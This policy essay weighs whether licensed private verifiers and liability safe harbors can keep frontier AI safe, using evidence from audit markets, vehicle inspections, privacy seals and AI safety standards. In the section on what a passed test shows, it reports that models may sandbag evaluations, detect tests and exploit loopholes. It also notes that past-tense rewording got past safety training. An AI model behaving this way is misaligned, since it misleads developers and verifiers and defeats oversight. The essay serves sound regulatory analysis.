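Hadfield and Clark add that a government could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than, say, 1,000 companies. That advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. They concede that an industry with two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market for regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must risk losing them.

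*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the regulatory markets proposal, already argued that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its license. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count the accidents of self-driving cars under each regulator, but it can't count the biological attacks that a testing company prevented. In that example, the expert group has to judge the company's methods instead. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have weakened this safeguard further by letting each verifier write its own standard.

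### Why a verifier might go easy on its clients

The case against competing verifiers runs as follows:

1. A developer chooses its verifier, pays it, and can leave.
2. The developer wants its certificate as cheaply and quickly as possible. The people whom a bad certificate would hurt have no part in the choice.
3. A verifier that fails a model, or holds up its release for a month, may lose the client to an easier rival.
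4. Strict verifiers therefore lose business until they relax or close.
5. The licensing body doesn't stop this, because it lacks the staff or the skill to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

A company that wants to impress its customers may prefer a strict certifier, since a seal that any company can get is worth little. But a safe harbor gives the same legal protection whether the certifier was strict or lenient, so it weakens this reason to choose a strict one.

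The fifth step matters most, because a capable licensing body could stop the process there. But governments would turn to private verifiers largely because they can't hire enough experts themselves. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and that the government would still need technical staff and ample funding to catch them. They cite two cautionary examples from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had far too little money to supervise it.

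A race to the bottom occurs when verifiers compete by offering easier certification. Regulatory capture can happen even without competition. Developers and verifiers may lobby the licensing body, supply most of its information and offer its staff future jobs, until it is no longer willing to discipline anyone.

Established developers may also use the standards against their rivals by pressing for requirements that they already meet but a startup can't afford, which would make certification too hard to get. They would have an advantage in writing such rules. Hadfield and Clark note that most members of committees that write international technical standards work for companies that will adopt them, and that large corporations can spare full-time staff for the job more easily than small firms or public interest groups.

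Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. If a state appointed a single verifier, developers could no longer choose a lenient one, but they would have only one organization to win over. If it licensed many verifiers, a startup could more easily find one that understood its business, but developers could also more easily find a lenient one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether clients corrupt their auditors comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which tested a different system in collaboration with the regulator.

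The existing rules looked strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could take on no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the regulator found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's reports on other plants. This power resembles Ball's rule that if a verifier loses its license, all its clients lose their protection.

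But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
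- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

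Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings truly within the limit barely changed.

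Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, in which the plant no longer chose and paid them. The false reports therefore can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms that a better licensing exam would have kept out.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They think each change depends on the others. Surprise checks would do little if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and a fixed fee would do little if the plant could add a bribe. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. That evidence is weaker because no randomly chosen group of auditors kept the old pay.

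Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again with the same instrument, but two competent teams might test the same AI model for dangerous abilities and honestly disagree.

### Vehicle inspections in New York and Chile

Studies of car inspections show the effects of competition more directly. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 emissions tests by 11,423 private businesses, mostly repair shops, in New York State. Where the state fixes the price of a test, a shop can't attract drivers by charging less, but it may win years of repair work from a grateful owner by passing a car that should fail.

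Shops with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New shops were the most lenient, since they had few customers and needed to attract more. Shops whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition. The effect of competition was also larger for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, so differences between the cars are less likely to explain it.

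The effect was small, though. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) estimate that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the 93 percent pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. They argue that New York already had so much competition that one more shop made little difference. To measure the full effect, they needed places where a monopoly had ended.

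In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. A study of more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old found that when the government let in a competitor, the chance that a car passed at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90 to 95 percent, which means inspectors rejected about half as many cars. The change was largest where a company that had been the only one in its area gained a competitor, and it began at least six months before the new company opened. The existing company was apparently building a reputation for easy passes before the competitor arrived.

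Barahona and his co-authors also found that air pollution rose by about 20 percent in areas with a new competitor. The effect is surprisingly large, and they acknowledge that a California study found no measurable air quality benefit from repairing cars that had failed. Their results on pass rates are more convincing because they compare the same cars and companies before and after the change.

In a model of two competing companies, either both report honestly or both cheat. Both would do better by being honest, because they share the same customers either way and cheating could cost them their government contracts. In Chile, the companies cheated anyway. If verifiers behave similarly, a state can't assume that two would be safer than one, and frontier AI may not have enough developers to support many more than two.

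Unlike drivers, frontier developers are few, large and constantly in the news, so a verifier that approved a dangerous model might ruin its reputation. But each developer's business would also be worth far more to a verifier than one driver's is to a repair shop. Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because a few agencies rate large companies that pay for the service. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

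Lenient inspectors can also undo a tougher standard. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Ball hopes that verifiers will keep raising their standards as AI improves, but a stricter standard on paper might similarly improve test results without making models safer.

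### Privacy seals and the children's privacy safe harbor

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites and gave its clients a seal to display. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's earlier *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, which used a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, reported that 5.4 percent of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. Edelman relied on ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically, and disclosed that he was on its advisory board.

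Edelman's (2006) explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous one does, and it will get the seal if the certifier doesn't check carefully. Edelman also pointed out that certifiers may earn a fee for every certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn its seal, and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have improved its clients' sites but left them worse than the average site. According to Datamation, a rival seal, BBBOnline, required a more laborious review and appeared on only 600 to 700 sites, while TRUSTe's appeared on more than 2,400. That fits the theory that more lenient certifiers win more clients, though a slow review would limit growth even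 if no one wanted leniency.

A voluntary AI safe harbor could also attract careless developers in particular. Developers that expect the most lawsuits have the most to gain from a certificate, and they may expect those lawsuits because their safeguards are poor. Compulsory audits avoid this problem because developers have to take part however careful they are.

TRUSTe also took part in the existing system most similar to licensed AI verifiers. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programs that check how websites treat children's data. Each program's rules must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does. Certified websites count as complying with the federal rule and are therefore shielded from government enforcement.

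In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of missing more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised to carry out between 2006 and 2013. The reviews were for its privacy seals in general, not just those for children's sites. TRUSTe said it had missed under 10 percent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of wrongly presenting itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. FTC (2015) announced the final order, which banned further misrepresentations and gave TRUSTe new duties as a COPPA program. New York's attorney general later accused TRUSTe of failing to scan children's sites for illegal tracking during its yearly reviews.

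The FTC first removed a program from its list of approved COPPA safe harbors in 2021, about two decades after the rule took effect. That year it warned Aristotle, one of seven approved programs, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's reply did not satisfy the agency's staff, who told the company they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and the agency announced in August that it had removed the company from the list. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when websites fund the organizations that are supposed to police them.

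TRUSTe's alleged failures were about as easy to detect as a certifier's can be, because anyone with access to its records could have counted the reviews. Yet the complaint came eight years after the first missed reviews. A licensing body for AI would have to detect much subtler failures, such as a verifier running every required test but giving its testers too little time to find a way around the safeguards.

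### What happens when victims sue the certifier

Fear of being sued could make a verifier stricter even if the licensing body never noticed a problem. Patients sued the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, for example, over breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system before it could sell implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to do this. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It went bankrupt after French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, and patients sought compensation from the certifier instead.

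Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The certifier had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It had not examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a certifier. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the scandal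 broke.

A legislature that wanted AI verifiers to fear lawsuits should therefore specify what they owe to third parties and what they must check. Otherwise a verifier could argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that it had reviewed the procedures it was supposed to. If the law required verifiers to test safeguards properly, the pension fund in the earlier example could sue the verifier for missing the weak fraud filter, even though the safe harbor protected the developer.

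The fund might not recover much. A small testing company can't pay $50 million unless it has insurance, and insurers may charge a great deal to cover the mistakes of a new profession. Some verifiers would leave a market that already has few. A jury in the lawsuit would also have to decide again how much safety testing was enough, which Ball wants to avoid. Capping the verifier's liability and requiring insurance up to that cap would limit these problems while still leaving the verifier with money at stake.

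### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

A government could instead reward verifiers for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two kinds of reward using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. A bounty pays a private regulator only when it catches unsafe behavior. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behavior it should have caught.

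Bounties can fail if developers adjust their behavior to how careful their verifier is. Suppose a careful audit costs a verifier $3 million more than a superficial one, and the reward is $10 million. The developer behaves safely if its verifier is careful and cuts corners otherwise. Assume for now that the government discovers every violation the verifier misses. The table shows the verifier's gain in millions of dollars.

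| Verifier's audit | Developer's response | Gain under a bounty | Gain under a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Behaves safely | −3 | 7 |
| Superficial | Cuts corners | 0 | 0 |

A bounty pays verifiers only for catching violations, so a careful verifier loses the money it spent on an audit if the developer behaved well. Verifiers learn to audit superficially, and developers then learn that they can cut corners. The vigilant incentive pays a careful verifier even when the developer behaved well.

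The second scheme still needs a competent government. If the government discovered only 20 percent of missed violations, a superficial verifier would keep its reward 80 percent of the time and gain $8 million on average, more than the careful verifier's $7 million. In this example, careful audits pay only if the government discovers at least 30 percent of missed violations. Vigilant incentives therefore reduce how much checking a government has to do but don't eliminate it.

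### Which safeguards would work for AI

Ball's rule on lost licenses gives developers a reason to avoid a verifier with a bad record, because they could lose their own safe harbor over another client's violation. But the rule deters verifiers most when they have many clients.

Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year, and it discovers that one of them has broken the standard. If it revokes the certificate, the client will take its $5 million elsewhere. If it keeps quiet, it risks losing its license and the whole $20 million. A verifier that considers only the money will keep quiet unless the chance of losing its license is above 25 percent. With 20 such clients, it would revoke the certificate if the chance was above 5 percent. Frontier AI has few developers, so each verifier would have few clients, and the licensing body would have to catch a large share of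 negligent verifiers to deter them.

Gujarat's regulator could already void a decertified auditor's other reports, but false reports were still common. The penalty didn't deter auditors who expected nobody to check. It might work better alongside regular checks. Duflo and colleagues think the new system may have succeeded partly because auditors feared decertification more.

A statute would also have to specify whether developers stay protected from liability for harm that occurred before the verifier lost its license. If they do, the pension fund gains nothing from the discovery that the certificate was worthless. If they lose protection retroactively, even a careful developer can't rely on its certificate, and the safe harbor no longer offers the predictability that Ball wants.

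Conflict-of-interest rules can stop a verifier from owning shares in a client or sharing directors with it, but the client's fee is itself a conflict. SB 813 bars operational and management dependence while letting the company under review pay its verifier. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could serve one plant, but that wasn't enough to keep auditors strict.

Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, because this keeps regulators efficient. The New York study is evidence against easy switching, because the shops surest of keeping their customers responded least to competition. A state could compromise by making developers keep a verifier for several years, or by letting them switch only with the licensing body's permission. Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning drivers to inspection stations and letting them switch if they pay a tax or trade places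 with another driver.

Random assignment would go further, but if each verifier writes its own standard, a developer's legal duties would depend on chance. The state would first have to set a common minimum standard, as SB 813 began to do in April 2025. Verifiers could still compete, but to satisfy the state rather than their clients, if the state sent more developers to those whose findings held up best when someone repeated their tests.

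Pooled payment is easier to arrange. Developers would pay into a common fund at a fixed rate, and the fund would pay the verifiers. Anthropic proposed something similar in 2026. However, neither pooled payment nor random assignment fully solves the problem in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that dislikes its verifier can leave the scheme. If enough developers left, the verifiers would have no work. The plants in Gujarat had to submit audits by law, so the trial can't show how well these reforms work when clients are free to quit.

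Repeat checks may be the most useful safeguard, and in one respect they are easier for AI than for factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that the verifier tested and give it to a second team. That team should not compete with the verifier for clients. The engineering colleges in Gujarat never audited the plants whose readings they checked, and a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the repeat checks for AI.

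A second team will sometimes find a weakness that the verifier missed just because it was lucky or had a better idea. So a state shouldn't punish a verifier for every miss, but it could look for a pattern across many tests. With only a handful of developers, that pattern might take years to appear. If developers cooperated, the licensing body could shorten the wait by secretly planting flaws in test versions of a model and counting how many each verifier finds.

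### Would a state dare to revoke a license?

A state might license two verifiers, each certifying three frontier developers, and later discover that one has been ignoring violations. Under Ball's rule, revoking that verifier's license would immediately expose half the industry to lawsuits, including any developer that had followed every rule. The other verifier probably couldn't take on three large clients quickly, and without a competitor it would have little reason to be strict. The developers would lobby against revocation, and they could fairly say that innocent companies would suffer.

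The FTC faced much lower stakes with its COPPA programs. It had six other approved programs when it moved against Aristotle, whose clients lost only their favorable treatment under one privacy law. Even so, the agency removed no program for two decades, and it removed Aristotle only after the company had withdrawn. The FTC may not have been timid, since the other programs may have done good work, but it never had to show that it would revoke approval against a program's will. Barahona and his co-authors doubt that any government could credibly threaten Chile's inspection companies with more than the loss of their contracts, and that threat did not keep the companies honest.

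A licensing body would find smaller penalties easier to use. It could fine the verifier, cut its fees, stop it from taking new clients, or cancel only the certificates it had issued carelessly. If it had to revoke a license, it could give innocent clients six months to find another verifier while a government team repeated the most important tests. That would protect them from a sudden loss, but it would also remove some of their reason to choose a strict verifier.

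The strength of the safe harbor also affects the decision to revoke a verifier's license. If a certificate is only evidence for a jury, as in California, a developer whose verifier loses its license loses some helpful evidence, but if the certificate gives near-immunity, the developer might suddenly face claims worth billions of dollars. As a state attaches more protection to certification, it has a greater need for verifiers to fear revocation, but revocation also becomes harder to carry out.

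## Whether there is a safety standard worth certifying

Even a verifier that no client could corrupt would need a standard to apply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that nobody has yet written criteria for auditing frontier AI that are both detailed enough and universally accepted. The paper's dozens of authors include professional testers of frontier models, as well as Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, though not every author endorses every claim.

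### Process, behavior and outcomes

A standard can cover a developer's procedures, its model's behavior in tests, or the harm the model does in use. A standard against AI-enabled fraud could take any of these forms:

- A process standard might require the developer to assess the risk of fraud, put a named manager in charge of it, and record every decision about the safeguards.
- A behavior standard might require the model to refuse at least 99 percent of a large set of fraudulent requests.
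- An outcome standard might limit the number of successful frauds per million conversations.

Process standards are the easiest to audit, because a verifier can read the records and interview the staff. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release an unsafe model. In the pension fund example, an engineer warned her managers about the fraud filter, and one of them replied that the fix could wait. If the standard only required managers to answer such warnings in writing, these messages would help the developer keep its certificate, even though they would persuade a jury that it had been careless.

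Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research finding that critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance. Their more encouraging example is DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that requires developers to document and trace their work from start to finish. They argue that it made real oversight possible without stifling innovation.

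In mature safety-critical industries such as aviation, though, products often have to meet numerical reliability targets as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. It also found little evidence on how well developers' risk management works in practice. A verifier can therefore confirm that a developer followed its procedures without knowing whether those procedures make a model safer.

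Behavior standards are closer to what a victim complains about, and it is clear when a model fails one. But a high pass mark may offer little protection against a determined criminal. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of fraudulent requests, and each new wording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. A gang that tries 500 wordings has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

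Outcome standards measure what the public cares about and leave the methods to the developer. However, a new model has no record, victims often don't know that AI played a part, and disasters are too rare to give a reliable rate. Outcome standards are also better suited to setting fines than to granting immunity from lawsuits. If the limit were ten frauds per million conversations, the developer would still hold its certificate after the ninth, and the ninth victim would have no claim even if the developer could easily have prevented the fraud.

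California considered an outcome standard and then dropped it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 813, as McNerney amended it in June 2026, called for an advanced standard requiring systems to achieve "demonstrable outcomes". The criteria included whether the risk was appropriate given the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. The state commission would have had to work out how to measure whether a system met them. The enacted law instead defines a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems, which is much closer to a process standard.

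### The candidates in 2026

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is the candidate that state laws such as Texas's already cite. It describes how an organization should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI. It is voluntary, and each organization decides how much risk to tolerate, so there is no clear way to fail it. Kierans and colleagues call it a strong foundation but want six improvements, including written reasons for trade-offs between risks, less reliance on automated decisions about risk, and guidance on not overlooking uncomfortable facts. All six concern process, so even the improved framework would not specify how dangerous a model must be before a developer should hold it back.

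ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is more suitable for certification because it contains firm requirements. A company must have an AI management system with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. A company can fail certification if, for instance, it never carries out the internal audits. But the certificate covers the management system rather than any model, and the same standard applies to a frontier developer and to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices.

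The European Union's code of practice deals more directly with frontier models. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers that sign must write a safety framework, test their models for severe risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen signatories by December 2025, though most do not build frontier models.

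A developer can fail the European code by skipping a required step. The code is voluntary, but regulators can respond because the duties in the AI Act are binding. However, the developer proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

Developers' own safety frameworks come closest to setting limits on dangerous abilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many contain if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues summarize, OpenAI would halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until its safeguards met a matching standard, and Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk. These promises have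 had some effect, as several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

A developer can fail this kind of standard by breaking its promise, but it can also change the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

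| Standard | What it mainly covers | How a developer could fail | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Process | No clear way to fail | The organization |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Missing or ineffective management procedures | The organization |
| EU code of practice | Process, including required testing | Skipping a required step | The developer, under EU supervision |
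| Developers' own frameworks | Process and tested behavior | Breaking its own commitments | The developer |

A certificate based on any of these would mainly show that a developer does what it promised to do. That is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to take away a victim's claim, because the promise itself may be weak.

Illinois's new audit law has a similar limitation. Auditors must report whether a developer substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but the trade groups that opposed California's AB 1405 say AI auditing has no comprehensive standards yet.

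### What a passed test shows

A legislature could write its own behavior standard, but it would have to rely on tests that often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they describe, models that researchers adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Other researchers got around safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

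AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models performed worse when they were being evaluated, which could hide a dangerous ability. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed its cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, so its test results could mislead both the developer and the verifier even if both are honest.

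Another method is red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. It adapts better to a particular model than a fixed test does, but the results depend on who takes part, how many rounds of attacks they run, and whether the model has access to tools. Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

Even if tests were perfectly realistic, a model that passed them could still fail many times in use. If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. Over 10 million similar requests, it could fail nearly 10,000 times.

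Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. An audit at that level typically lasts a few weeks and relies largely on what the company says. They say it can find basic safeguard failures and dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, but it can't detect abilities that only sophisticated techniques bring out, gaps between the company's documents and its practice, or deliberate concealment.

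The second level takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. It can expose sloppy practices and selective reporting of favorable results, but can miss problems in systems the auditors did not sample. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

One sample conclusion for a basic audit is suitably modest: in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Under a strong safe harbor, that limited finding would prevent anyone harmed by a cyberattack from recovering damages for the developer's carelessness.

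Tests are still worth running because a failed test can reveal a danger in time to fix it. A failed test is much better evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. Test results can therefore justify delaying a release or adding a safeguard even when they are too weak to justify ending a lawsuit.

### One certificate, from January to June

A certificate also goes out of date. Suppose that in January a verifier certifies a model that can only chat. In March the developer retrains it to sound friendlier, and in May adds tools for sending email and making phone calls. In June a gang uses those tools to steal $50 million from a pension fund, partly because the friendlier version is more likely to accept their false claim to be the fund's managers.

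The verifier never examined the system the gang used. The study of warm models suggests that the friendlier model might still have passed the January tests. The new tools made the system more dangerous even if the model had learned nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that developers may rely on a safeguard without testing it with the permissions and components used in deployment.

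Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer would have had a defense if the model or application held a certificate when the fund lost its money. The developer would have argued that this was the same model with improvements, and the fund would have replied that it was a different application. The outcome would probably have depended on the verifier's plan, which had to include technical thresholds for when an update required a new certificate.

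The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff found it unclear whether verifiers would certify developers or their products, and McNerney agreed in April to specify that they would certify particular models and applications. The staff also noted that a verifier could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market and then certify products in another. A specialist in chatbots could have certified an agent that sends email and makes calls. The bill required verifiers to keep documents for ten years, which would at least have helped the fund find out what the verifier had examined.

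The right trigger for renewal is hard to choose, as the table shows.

| When the developer needs a new certificate | After the March retraining? | After the May tools? | Does the January certificate cover the June fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | No | No | Yes |
| After a large increase in training computation | Probably not | No | Probably |
| After any change | Yes | Yes | No |
| After new tools or a marked change in test results | Only if the results changed | Yes | No |

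A trigger based on computation would not cover the tools. It could also fail to cover a model that became more capable because the developer let it use more computing power when answering. Bengio and colleagues say this method may weaken rules based on training computation.

Requiring a new certificate after any change to a model would be unworkable. Ball says that developers change their models nearly every week. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes a few weeks to a few months. A large developer could afford the fees, but if each audit took three weeks, the developer would usually have replaced a version before the verifier finished examining it.

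That rule would also discourage repairs. If fixing the fraud filter canceled the certificate, managers would have another reason to postpone the fix. A statute should let developers make urgent safety repairs at once and have the verifier review them afterward.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification." Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers use the model, and list the changes that require another review. It would be downgraded automatically if one of those conditions stopped holding. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the model's day-to-day behavior. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

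The clearest triggers for a new safety review under a safe harbor are new tools, wider permissions, weaker safeguards and serious incidents. Retraining is harder to judge, because tests may miss a harmful change. A statute could also limit how much protection a developer loses when it changes a system. Suppose a chatbot is certified in January and its developer later lets it send email and make phone calls. The January certificate could still protect the developer from claims about ordinary chat, but not from claims about email and phone calls until a verifier had examined those tools. Anyone harmed through the new tools before that review could sue, and the developer would not lose all its protection for adding a feature. A developer that failed to report the new tools should lose more protection, or it would have little reason to report them.

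The enacted version of SB 813 sets no expiry date for an audit. This omission matters less than it would if an audit made developers immune from liability, because a jury can give an old audit little weight.

### Would early protection freeze a weak standard?

Supporters of private standards argue that they can keep up with changes like these, while legislatures and courts cannot. McNerney told the Judiciary Committee that independent experts could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Bengio and colleagues also point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Case law can be just as slow. If the pension fund sued over the June fraud, an appeal court might rule on a model that nobody had used for years, or the parties might settle and leave no precedent.

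Supporters also argue, as Ball does, that judges and juries would otherwise set the standard without expertise. But courts hear expert witnesses and can already consider voluntary standards, so experts can influence the standard of care without deciding it. Speed is a stronger argument for private standards, since a verifier could add a newly discovered attack to its tests within weeks.

A standard that can be revised quickly will not necessarily become stricter, and Anthropic's new framework shows that a private standard can also become looser. Legal protection could make improvement less likely in three ways.

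The developers most affected would have a strong reason to resist a stricter standard. If the current version already protects them from lawsuits, a new one would add costs without adding protection. A state might also feel obliged to let them keep certificates they earned under the old rules.

People would also learn less from accidents under a safe harbor. If a certificate ends most lawsuits before discovery, victims can't uncover evidence about which safeguards failed, and the people who write the standard may never see it. Mandatory incident reports would supply much of this evidence if developers reported honestly.

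A standard can become entrenched because other rules refer to it. California's agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements, according to the text on GovBuddy. This avoids duplicate paperwork but favors existing process standards. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", whereas the June version of the bill required a review at least once a year.

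Brundage and colleagues warn that standardization should not lock in immature practices. In 2024 Anthropic argued for developing outside testing through trial and error, because "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It has since called for compulsory testing, but its earlier argument is still a reason not to grant strong liability protection at the outset. A state can run trial audits, compare the results with later incidents, and improve the standard without first limiting anyone's right to sue.

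A legislature that wanted to offer protection sooner could give the standard an expiry date. For example, certification could create a strong defense only if the licensing body had reviewed the standard within the past year and published its reasons for keeping or changing it. If the body missed the deadline, certificates would count only as ordinary evidence until it finished the review. Developers would then want the review done on time, though they would still lobby for an easy standard.
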